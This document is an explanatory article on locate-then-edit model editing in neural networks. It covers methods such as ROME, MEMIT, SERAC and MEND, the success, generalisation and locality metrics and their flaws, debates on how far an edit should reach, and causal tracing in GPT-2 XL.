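# Locate-then-edit model editing: choosing where to change a neural network and how to change it

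## What it means to edit a trained network

Model editing means changing what a trained neural network does on a few chosen inputs without changing its behaviour on others. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training sets these values through repeated small corrections over a large body of text or images, so a wrong answer can't be fixed by correcting a line of code. In most architectures, each prediction depends on all the parameters, so a change that corrects one answer can spoil others. Locate-then-edit methods first select which parameters to change, then compute the change.

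*Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) posed the problem of editing a trained network to correct serious errors, such as a self-driving car's vision system misreading a single image. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) extended the problem to facts in language models, which can go out of date. For example, a model may still attribute the marathon world record to Eliud Kipchoge long after another runner has broken it. The paper also gives other reasons for editing a model, which may have memorised private data by accident or picked up biases from its training text.

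Retraining would deal with all of these, but Zhu and colleagues point out that someone would first have to find and correct every passage in the training data that bears on the fact, then repeat the whole training run to change a handful of answers. A lookup table that overrides the network on known bad inputs needs almost no resources, but Sinitsin and colleagues note that it fails when a question is reworded or an object is seen from a new camera angle.

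### Two examples

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes an edit that makes a language model say that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, is in Paris. The GPT models of that time reliably completed "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". Researchers write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, in this case (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object with Paris. The new fact is deliberately false. An unedited model gives "Paris" a low probability, so if the edited model answers "Paris", the edit produced that answer.

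The other edit corrects an image classifier that mistakes volleyball for basketball. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected photographs from Flickr and looked for those on which a standard classifier disagreed most with a stronger one. The stronger network classified 123 of the pictures as volleyball, while the standard one classified them as basketball. An editing method receives one of these pictures with its correct label. A good edit would also correct the classifier's predictions on the other 122 without changing its predictions on pictures of basketball games. No triple describes this error, and nobody can say in advance which feature of the picture causes it.

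### The parts of a transformer

Both networks are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models and many vision models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of a word. In a vision transformer, each token is a square patch of the image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, yields 196 tokens, and the network adds one "class token" that belongs to no patch. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, twelve in the volleyball classifier.

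The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Layers add to it and never overwrite it:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. Its output at each position is a weighted mixture of information from that position and others. In a GPT-style model, the mixture draws only on that position and earlier ones. This matters for editing because the stream at "Needle" in "The Space Needle" is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about its city or its architect. In a vision transformer, every patch can draw on every other.

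The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately:

MLP(x) = W_down · f(W_up · x)

Here x is the stream vector at that position, after some rescaling. The up-projection matrix W_up turns it into a longer vector, f pushes the negative entries to zero or close to it, and the down-projection matrix W_down brings the result back to the width of the stream. Most editing methods for transformers change entries of these matrices. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last token into a probability for each possible next token or, in the classifier, the stream at the class token into a probability for each category.

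Training also requires a loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the target answer. If the target is "Paris", the loss is close to zero when the network gives "Paris" a probability near one, and large when that probability is near zero. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter, equal to the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and subtracts a small multiple of it from the parameters. Fine-tuning continues this process on new examples, usually a small number of them.

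### Where to edit and how to edit

Let θ stand for all the parameters of a network in one long list. Any edit to the weights then takes the form in which Yang and colleagues write it:

θ_new = θ_old + m ⊙ Δ

The change Δ has one number for each parameter. The edit mask m has a one for each parameter the edit may change and a zero for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For example, if a network has parameters (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), a change of (0.3, 0.4, −0.1) with a mask of (0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.8, 2.0). Choosing m determines where to edit, and choosing Δ determines how. A mask may cover one whole matrix or pick out scattered parts of several. The sparsest masks that Yang and colleagues tried select 5% of the weights in three MLP layers, or 0.83% of the whole network.

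Any edit fits the formula with a mask of all ones, since Δ can contain zeros. The mask is meaningful because a locate-then-edit method chooses it before computing the change.

In full fine-tuning, the mask is all ones and gradient descent supplies Δ. Sinitsin and colleagues tried it on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, by assigning a random label to a test image and taking gradient steps until the network gave that label. This worked in 98.8% of 1,000 edits and took between three and four steps on average. But a single edit changed the error rate on the whole test set, initially 6.3%, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The damage was worse in language models. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on the changed facts alone, with no limit on how far the weights could move, accuracy on the other facts fell almost to zero.

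Sinitsin and colleagues also tried other masks. ResNet-18 has four successive chains of layers, and they edited each chain with the rest frozen. They compared plain gradient descent with RMSProp, a variant that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. The table gives the average shift in test error, in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Part edited | Plain gradient descent | RMSProp |
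|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3.8 | 2.29 |
| First chain | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| Second chain | 7.7 | 1.85 |
| Third chain | 5.3 | 1.77 |
| Fourth chain | 4.76 | 1.99 |

With RMSProp, editing only the third chain did less damage than editing the whole network, while editing only the first chain did about ten times as much. With plain gradient descent, editing any single chain did more damage than editing the whole network. So even in this small 2020 experiment, the best place to edit depended on the rule for computing the change.

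The choice of mask matters even though many different masks allow the network to produce the wanted answer. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. An edit request fixes the output for one piece of text, say "The Space Needle is located in the city of Paris". It does not specify what the model should do with any other prompt, such as a question about which country the tower is in. Infinitely many networks can fit the request perfectly, with the same loss, and still differ on that question. Which one the edit produces depends on the starting weights, the optimiser and its settings, and the mask, which excludes every network that differs from the original outside the chosen parameters. On this account, choosing a mask means assuming that the networks it allows behave sensibly on other prompts, which the request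 does not guarantee.

### Three families of methods

Surveys usually sort editing methods into external memories, auxiliary networks and locate-then-edit. But Ye and colleagues include fine-tuning and leave out external memories, and *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds methods that train extra parameters while keeping the original ones frozen.

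External-memory methods store edits outside the network and leave its weights unchanged. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes SERAC, which keeps edits as text in a cache, for instance "Where is the Space Needle? Paris". When a question arrives, a small network called the scope classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies to it. If the highest estimate reaches 0.5, a separate "counterfactual model" answers, with the question and that edit as its input. Otherwise the original network answers. Edits cannot damage one another through shared weights, and one trained SERAC editor can serve several base models. However, the system depends on the scope classifier and inherits its mistakes, and Yang and colleagues add that memory methods have trouble with very large numbers of edits.

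For language models, memories are also a strong alternative to every method that changes weights. Ren and colleagues compared parameter-editing methods with a simple retrieval baseline, which looks up the relevant stored text and gives it to the model along with the question. Retrieval did better in every condition they tested, and the parameter edits consistently harmed the models' core abilities. An advantage of changing the weights is that the edited model needs no extra computation to answer. The comparison also has little bearing on the volleyball classifier, which takes no text and so has no prompt where a retrieved fact could be added.

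Auxiliary networks, or hypernetworks, learn to predict the weight change. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) trained one that takes a question, the model's current answer, the desired answer and the gradient, and outputs the weight change Δ. One of their test models gave the capital of Namibia as "Namibia", and the edit changed this to "Windhoek". During training, the hypernetwork must make the desired answer likely for the question and its paraphrases, while keeping the model's output probabilities on other inputs within a set distance of the originals. A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has a gradient with 100 million entries, which is too many for a network to take in and output directly. MEND, the method Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, avoids this problem by using the fact that the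 gradient of a weight matrix at a single token is the product of one column vector and one row vector. The auxiliary network therefore needs only those two vectors, which contain 20,000 numbers. It trained in under a day on one graphics processor, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

Hypernetwork methods focus mainly on how to change the network. MEND edits only layers chosen by hand. De Cao and colleagues let their hypernetwork change any part of the model, and found that its changes were concentrated in a small subset of components although nothing in the training rewarded this. The drawbacks are that the hypernetwork needs example edits to train on and must be retrained for each new base model. *SUIT* (2025), a more recent locate-then-edit paper, adds that hypernetworks often perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of edits and on long sequences of edits.

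Locate-then-edit methods choose which part of a network to change before computing the change. The approach began with image generators. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) wanted to change a rule in a generator, for example so that trees grow from the tops of church towers. When they adjusted all the weights to match a few altered pictures, the generator reproduced those pictures, but the change did not generalize. When they confined the change to one layer, and within it to one direction computed from the layer's typical inputs, a single example could be enough. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) applied the method to image classifiers in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. They took one picture of a police van, replaced the road in it with snow, and edited one layer so that it treated the snowy road as a road. The classifier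 then made fewer errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, whereas fine-tuning on the same picture brought no improvement. On 246 other test pictures containing snow, the edited classifier gave three fewer correct answers than the original.

Meng and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2022 with ROME, which stores one fact by changing one down-projection matrix. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended it to thousands of facts at once with MEMIT. By October 2026, the field had concentrated on locate-then-edit, according to Ye and colleagues.

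The earlier methods suit the volleyball error less well than the Space Needle example. The sentence about the tower names its subject, so an editor knows which tokens to examine. The method of Santurkar and colleagues likewise needs a person to supply the unfamiliar concept, its outline in the picture and the familiar concept to replace it. Yang and colleagues observe that such details may not be available when a network labels a volleyball match as basketball. They therefore trained a network to produce the mask of parameters to edit from the picture itself, then made the change by fine-tuning with RMSProp.

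## Success, generalisation and locality, and how they are measured

The Space Needle edit and the volleyball edit must meet the same three conditions, which Yang and colleagues write as equations. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with parameters θ on the input x. An edit request is a pair (x, y) of an input and the output it should have. The neighbourhood N(x, y) contains the other inputs whose outputs should also change, each paired with its correct output.

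- Success: f(x; θ_new) = y
- Generalisation: f(x′; θ_new) = y′ for every pair (x′, y′) in N(x, y)
- Locality: f(x′; θ_new) = f(x′; θ_old) for every input x′ outside N(x, y)

Many papers use "reliability" or "efficacy" for success and "specificity" for locality.

Generalisation measures whether the edited network gives the correct answer, while locality measures whether it gives the same answer as before the edit. An edit that happens to correct an unrelated mistake therefore counts against locality.

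Success concerns only the edited input, but generalisation and locality depend on where the neighbourhood ends. If an edit changes the answer to another input, the change may count as good generalisation when that input lies inside the neighbourhood, but it counts as damage when the input lies just outside.

### Where the neighbourhood ends

Mitchell and colleagues define the scope of an edit as all the inputs whose true answer it affects. They call an in-scope input hard if connecting it with the edit takes some reasoning, and an out-of-scope input hard if it resembles the edit but should keep its old answer.

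After the edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also answer "Paris" to a paraphrase such as "In which city would a visitor find the Space Needle?", which is inside the edit's neighbourhood under any definition. Questions about Pike Place Market, another Seattle landmark, are outside it, so the model should still place the market in Seattle.

Definitions of scope disagree on whether the edit should change the answer to which country the Space Needle is in. By Mitchell and colleagues' definition, the question is in scope and the answer should become France. They tested edits on questions of this type. For example, after an edit naming Boris Johnson as the UK's prime minister, the model should also reject the statement that Theresa May holds the post. But if the neighbourhood contains only rewordings of the request, the country question falls outside it, and an edited model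 that answers "France" fails on locality because the answer should remain the United States.

Reversed statements raise the same problem. Meng and colleagues found that their edits work in only one direction, so editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not also edit "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". Whether this is a failure of generalisation depends on whether the reversed sentence belongs to the neighbourhood.

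For images, Yang and colleagues count two pictures as neighbours if they are semantically similar, "such as belonging to the same category or subpopulation". Suppose an edit corrects a volleyball photograph that the classifier mistook for basketball. Another volleyball photograph mistaken for basketball is a neighbour by either criterion. A volleyball photograph mistaken for a parachute is a neighbour by category, so the edit should correct it too. It may not be a neighbour by subpopulation, because the error is different, and locality would then require the classifier to keep answering "parachute".

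Questions that are clearly out of scope vary in difficulty. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) compared questions about similar subjects with questions about the edited subject that were unrelated to the edit, such as who designed the Space Needle. SERAC, the memory method with a scope classifier, preserved the original behaviour on 89.3% of the similar-subject questions but only 33.1% of the same-subject ones. Its classifier had probably learned to treat any mention of the subject as a sign that the edit applied. Training it on extra examples of same-subject questions raised the score on them to 63.4%.

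### CounterFact and zsRE

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to distinguish a real change of fact from mere repetition of the new words. It has 21,919 records. Each contains one edit request with a false object, two paraphrase prompts and ten "neighbourhood prompts". The neighbourhood prompts test locality. They concern similar subjects whose answers should not change, so despite their name they lie outside N(x, y).

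The records come from ParaRel, a collection of facts with several hand-written sentence templates for each relation. One template supplies the edit prompt and two others supply the paraphrases. The false object comes from another fact with the same relation, so a city replaces a city. To find neighbouring subjects, Meng and colleagues searched Wikidata, a public database, for others with the same true object. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the neighbourhood prompts might concern the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées. They chose these subjects because a model is likely to represent them with vectors similar to the edited subject's, so the edit is more likely to affect them than it is to affect random subjects.

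The main scores compare the probabilities of two answers. For the Space Needle edit, o_new is "Paris" and o_true is "Seattle".

- Efficacy score (ES): the share of edits after which P(o_new) > P(o_true) on the edit prompt
- Paraphrase score (PS): the same share on the paraphrase prompts
- Neighbourhood score (NS): the share of neighbourhood prompts on which P(o_true) > P(o_new)
- Overall score: S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS)

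S is a harmonic mean, which stays low if any of its parts is low. One hypernetwork scored 100 for efficacy, 97.0 on paraphrases and 5.5 on neighbourhood prompts. The ordinary average is 67.5, but S is 14.9. The unedited GPT-2 XL scored 22.2, 24.7 and 78.1, for an S of 30.5. It already gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in over a fifth of cases, so a perfectly local edit would leave the neighbourhood score at about 78 instead of 100.

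These scores ignore every answer except the two candidates. If an edited model gives "Paris" a probability of 2% and "Seattle" 1%, the edit counts as a success, although the model will probably answer with something else. Meng and colleagues therefore also report the average difference between the two probabilities. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, rescaled the differences to run from 0 to 1. Their rewrite score is the rise in the probability of the new object divided by the largest rise possible:

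rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Their neighbourhood score compares the model before and after the edit:

neighbourhood score = 1 − |p_after − p_before| / (0.5 + |p_before − 0.5|)

Here p is the probability of the false object on a neighbourhood prompt. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 2% to 10% on a prompt about Pike Place Market's location. The largest possible change is 98 percentage points, so the score is 1 − 0.08/0.98, or about 0.92. Under CounterFact's original score, the same prompt scores 1 as long as "Seattle" remains more likely than "Paris".

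CounterFact also includes prompts for generating longer passages. A consistency score measures how closely a passage's vocabulary matches Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new property. A fluency score measures the variety of word pairs and triples, and drops when the text becomes repetitive. After one edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated a passage saying that Curie "wrote medicine medicine medicine". The fluency score detects failures like this but misses smaller ones. ROME and a constrained form of fine-tuning had almost identical fluency scores, 621.9 and 621.4, yet 15 volunteers who compared their texts tended to find ROME's less fluent.

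The other common test set, zsRE, began as a collection of questions for extracting relations from text, and De Cao and colleagues adapted it for editing. In the version that Meng and colleagues used, each of the 10,000 records contains a fact to edit, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact picked at random. The scores are accuracies, which measure how often the edited model's most probable answer is the new object for the edited fact and its paraphrase, and the correct object for the unrelated fact.

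Randomly chosen facts make a weak test of locality. On zsRE, seven editing methods scored between 23.2 and 24.9 for locality, against 24.2 for the unedited GPT-2 XL. On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, scores after editing the same model ranged from 5.5 to 75.4. Neither benchmark's standard scores cover the country question. Tests for such consequences are described in the discussion of what else changes when one fact is edited.

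### Scores for image classifiers

Yang and colleagues divide their test images into 18 groups, 16 of natural photographs and two of AI-generated pictures. The photographs within each group share the same correct label and the same wrong prediction. For example, the 123 volleyball pictures that the classifier labels as basketball form one group. The success rate is the share of edits after which the classifier correctly labels the picture that the edit targeted.

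For the generalisation rate, they edit the original classifier on one picture, test it on every other picture in the group, and repeat this for each picture:

generalisation rate = correct answers / (n × (n − 1))

With n = 123, the volleyball group alone requires 15,006 tests. The results are then averaged over the 18 groups. Because the group defines the neighbourhood, the rate measures how often an edit corrects the same mistake in other pictures. It does not cover volleyball pictures that the classifier gets wrong in other ways.

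The locality rate is the share of unrelated pictures that still get the right label after an edit, averaged over all edits. Ordinary test pictures would make this test too easy, because most of them lie far from the decision boundary, the point where two categories are equally probable, and a small change in the weights rarely alters their predicted labels. Yang and colleagues therefore picked 2,071 images close to the boundary from three collections, including sketches and artistic renderings. If the locality rate on these images is 90%, an edit probably causes errors on less than a tenth of ordinary photographs. *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, which removes features linked to the wrong prediction, also reports generalisation and locality.

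### Teacher forcing and free generation

A classifier answers in one step, but a language model may need several tokens to give a name. In ordinary use, it generates them one at a time, each based on the question and the tokens it has already produced. Many editing papers use teacher forcing instead. The evaluator appends the correct answer to the question, runs the model once over the whole text, and counts how many of the answer's tokens the model predicts correctly when given the correct tokens before them.

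Suppose an edit should change someone's employer to "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", but the edited model still begins its answer with "Illinois". In free generation, the answer is wrong. Under teacher forcing, the model gets the first word wrong but then receives "Massachusetts" as input, which makes "Institute of Technology" likely whatever the question was. If each word is one token and the model predicts those last three words, three of the four tokens are correct and the failed edit scores 75%.

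Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such scoring overstates the success of edits. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering collections, and edited models on questions the models had got wrong. The usual scoring gave about 96% success. When Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023, had to answer freely, average success over six editing methods was 38.5%. The new questions explain little of the gap, since the change of scoring also reduced average success across three models from 2023 and 2024, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

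Besides using teacher forcing, the usual scoring makes the test easier by cutting the answer off at the length of the correct one, giving credit for partly correct answers, and leaving out the instructions that would normally come before the question. The researchers varied these conditions on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8b. The table gives the results as percentages, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory modules.

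| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring, with teacher forcing | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 100 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
| Another language model judges the answer | 100 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
| Answer runs to its natural end | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
| Instructions precede the question | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

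Removing teacher forcing alone lowered ROME's score by less than two percentage points, while letting the answer run to its natural end lowered it by almost 48. But teacher forcing matters more than the second row suggests, because it also fixes the length of the answer. Its direct effect is larger when instructions precede the question. In that setting, switching to free generation with the other conditions unchanged reduced ROME's score from 93.0% to 85.1% and WISE's from 83.8% to 59.2%.

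Edited models make several kinds of error past the cut-off. One model, when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, gave "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeated the name. Another gave the right date for April Fools' Day, then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". The repeated name suggests that the edit worked but the model failed to stop, so the lower scores include some failures that have little to do with the edited fact, though a user would still see a bad answer.

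Some later work has changed its scoring accordingly. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core measure. It reports that existing methods often do well under teacher forcing but, after large changes to the weights, do much worse without it.

Even a correct free answer doesn't show how the edit produced it. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) compares editing with adversarial attacks, which look for the smallest change that makes a network give a chosen output. Editing methods also look for a small change that produces a chosen output, and that goal doesn't prevent them from using a shortcut unrelated to the meaning of the fact. A success score doesn't measure whether an edit used such a shortcut, so testing for one requires other prompts.

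### Problems with locality scores

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examine three common locality scores in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* S-accuracy requires the edited model to produce the whole reference answer exactly. T-accuracy is the share of the reference answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly under teacher forcing. C-accuracy compares the probabilities of the old and new objects, as CounterFact's neighbourhood score does. The paper identifies three faults in these scores.

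The scores use a reference answer from the dataset instead of the model's own earlier answer. The model may never have given the reference answer, or may have worded it differently, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Some questions also have no single correct answer. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) cites a CounterFact prompt about Tom Hanks's profession. The reference answer is "actor", but a Google search listed 13 professions.

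Fluent wording also raises T-accuracy and C-accuracy. As in the "Institute of Technology" example, some tokens of an answer are easy to predict from the others, even if the model has lost the fact.

The last fault is that the metrics score each item as either right or wrong, although an edit can shift a model's behaviour by any amount. An answer can be marked wrong under S-accuracy because of a harmless change of wording, and a large shift can leave C-accuracy unchanged if the model still ranks the old object above the new one.

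Liu and colleagues tested how common these problems are by putting 2,000 locality questions from each dataset to Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any edit. Another language model judged that only about 33% of its answers on zsRE, and 51% on CounterFact, agreed with the reference answers. Even for the zsRE answers that agreed, S-accuracy was 0.5%, because the model rarely used the reference answer's exact wording. T-accuracy was 40.6% for the zsRE answers that agreed and 37.6% for those that did not, so it hardly reflects whether the model has the fact.

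Liu and colleagues then tested whether the scores change when an edit does more damage. MEMIT's formula for the weight change includes a penalty on disturbing other inputs, with a strength λ that is usually 15,000. A weaker penalty should make locality worse. They made 2,000 edits at once at each of five values of λ, from 150 to 1.5 million. The table shows some of the CounterFact results and two measures they propose as replacements.

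| Penalty strength λ | S-accuracy (%) | C-accuracy (%) | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.3 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 |
| 15,000 | 23.4 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 |
| 150 | 23.0 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 |

Both new measures compare the model before and after the edit, using its probabilities for the first token after the question. The evaluator needs no reference answer and no teacher forcing. KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

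KL = Σ p_before(t) · log(p_before(t) / p_after(t))

The sum runs over all possible tokens t and is zero when the distributions are identical. Top-k overlap is the share of the k most probable tokens that stay among the top k after the edit. A larger k gives a finer scale, while top-1 overlap shows only whether the most probable token is the same. Like the formal definition of locality, these measures compare the network before and after the edit.

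Liu and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how closely each score's ranking of the edits matched their ranking by the size of the disturbance inside the network. A τ of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and a τ of about 0 means they are unrelated. KL divergence and the overlap measures had a τ of 1.00 on both CounterFact and zsRE. S-accuracy had a τ of 0.20 on CounterFact and 0.73 on zsRE, and T-accuracy had a τ of 0.60 on zsRE.

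C-accuracy showed a strong correlation of 0.87, and an even stronger one on two other models. With Llama, however, it was not very sensitive, moving by only 2.6 percentage points over a ten-thousandfold change in λ. On zsRE, S-accuracy rose from 0.2% before editing to 5.2% after 2,000 facts were edited at the usual setting. The edits may have made the model more likely to reply with a short, bare answer, rather than improving its memory of other facts.

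The choice of measure changes which methods look best. Among ten methods on zsRE, AdaEdit had the highest T-accuracy, 48.0%, but its top-1 overlap was only 13.8%, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT. Liu and colleagues also tested whether each measure ranked the ten methods similarly on CounterFact and zsRE. The rank correlation τ between the datasets was 0.97 for top-1 overlap and 0.28 for S-accuracy. It was −0.09 for the other older scores, C-accuracy on CounterFact and T-accuracy on zsRE, but some of that disagreement may come from comparing two different scores.

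The new measures cover only the first token, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so they miss changes later in the answer. They can also exaggerate damage. If the model used to answer "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and now answers "Seattle", the first token has changed but the fact has not. A top-1 overlap of 46% therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost 54% of its facts. The disturbance that Liu and colleagues use as a yardstick is also only an indirect sign of locality. Their experiments use older models, partly because newer ones may have been trained on the test sets.

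### How far an edit should reach

Even with a better locality score, someone still has to decide which answers should stay the same. Hase and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is often impossible. They list twelve open problems and treat model editing as a form of belief revision, the philosophical question of how a rational agent should fit new information into its existing beliefs. Philosophers have worked on this question for decades without settling which old beliefs an agent should give up.

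One difficulty is that new information can be consistent with many different states of the world. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. The edit doesn't determine which, so nobody can say what the model should answer about Obama's nationality. Simple requests can have the same problem. If the UK's prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new address could be almost anywhere.

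The right conclusion may also depend on what the model already believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple should count as evidence that all ravens are black. The apple settles the question if it was the last unseen object, but it is very weak evidence if billions remain unseen. Two rational agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same fact. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had taken a model's background beliefs into account.

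Edit requests also lack context, since they usually consist of a prompt and an answer, with no source or explanation. If the Space Needle is in Paris, someone may have moved it there, in which case the 1962 World's Fair it was built for still took place in Seattle. Or it may always have stood in Paris, and the fair may have taken place there too. "Paris" could also mean Paris, Texas, so the answer to the country question is less certain than it looked.

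A new fact often changes only how likely other claims are. Learning that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much, and averaging their estimates could hide the disagreement.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous, and they define it with a dataset of example inputs for which the model's output should change and others for which it should not. This makes the task definite enough to train and test an editor. A high score therefore shows that the editor agrees with the people who built the dataset, who may have chosen the wrong scope.

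Another reply is that much of the trouble comes from testing with false facts. When an edit corrects a real error, the facts usually determine the right answers to related questions. For example, the other volleyball photographs have correct labels however the classifier is edited. Hase and colleagues criticise testing edits that turn true answers into false ones, and cite evidence that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting mistakes. But true information can also be incomplete, as with the new species, so this reply only partly resolves the problem.

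Hase and colleagues propose to study editing where the right answer can be calculated. They trained a small language model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. A person's school, for instance, affects their probable occupation. A separate statistical model counted the same sentences and calculated what a rational agent should believe after each edit, using the rules of Bayesian probability:

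P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school)

The sum runs over all schools. An edit counts as some number of new observations that the person attended a particular school. This raises the probability of that school, which in turn shifts the person's probable occupation. The calculation gives every possible answer a probability instead of placing each question inside or outside a neighbourhood.

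The language model fell far short of this standard. The researchers made a very restricted kind of change to its down-projection matrices by fine-tuning. The edited model gave the requested answer every time, but when the edit should also have changed a related answer, such as the occupation, it gave the new answer only 1% of the time. The researchers caution that a larger model might do better. The method's answers are also exact only within the world they designed, because they chose which facts depend on which, and a different Bayesian model could set different targets.

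Some researchers describe language models as databases. On that view, a model need not keep its answers consistent, so someone who edits the city must also edit the country separately. The neighbourhood of an edit, meaning the other prompts whose answers should change with it, then includes little more than paraphrases. Hase and colleagues reply that chatbots are more than passive stores of text because developers train them to be truthful and consistent to some extent, though nobody knows how far this goes.

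Pinter and Elhadad went further in 2023 and argued against treating language models as editable stores of facts. One alternative they recommended was updating a collection of documents that the model can consult. Hase and colleagues disagree because they think developers need to be able to control individual beliefs in a model. Using documents does not settle how far a correction should reach either, since a model that reads that the Space Needle is in Paris still has to answer the question about its country. Pinter and Elhadad also recognise that the documents may conflict with what the model learned in training.

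## Locating a fact by causal tracing

GPT-2 XL, the main model in the 2022 experiments, has 48 layers, each with its own down-projection matrix. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide which of these matrices to change for the Space Needle edit. They damaged the input until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored single internal states to see which ones brought the answer back. The procedure leaves the weights unchanged.

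Causal tracing is a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a particular part of a system. Causal tracing is also called activation patching, according to *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026), which applies it to a model that handles both text and speech.

### The three runs

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so the subject has four tokens. Tracing requires three runs:

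1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual. The researcher saves the residual stream at every token and layer, and records the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the four subject tokens before the first layer. The noise spreads to every state that depends on them, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the corrupted run with restoration, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the researcher overwrites the stream with its saved clean value. The later layers then continue from this mixture of one clean state and many corrupted ones.

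Two differences summarise the results:

total effect = P_clean − P_corrupted

indirect effect = P_restored − P_corrupted

When Hase and colleagues traced this prompt, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring some middle layers at "le" raised the probability to 0.462, the indirect effect would be 0.461, half of the total. Hase and colleagues report this fraction instead of the raw difference to compare facts that a model predicts with different degrees of confidence.

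A full trace repeats the third run for every combination of token and layer. This prompt has nine tokens, so a model with 28 layers needs 252 restorations. Some results are known in advance. Restoring the last layer at the last token always returns the probability to its clean value, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. Restoring the input vector of "is" changes nothing, because it had no noise added to it.

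### The traces of GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly, using ten noise samples for each. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring a single state had large effects in two places. One was the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected. The other, unexpectedly, was a range of middle layers at the last token of the subject ("le" in this example). The average indirect effect there peaked at layer 15 with 8.7 points, almost half of the total effect. The best layer varied between facts, and restoring the state at each fact's most effective layer raised the average probability to 19.5%, an effect of about 11 points.

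Because the stream at layer 15 contains the output of every earlier layer, they also restored the MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring its outputs in the ten layers centred on layer 32 had an effect of about 8 points.

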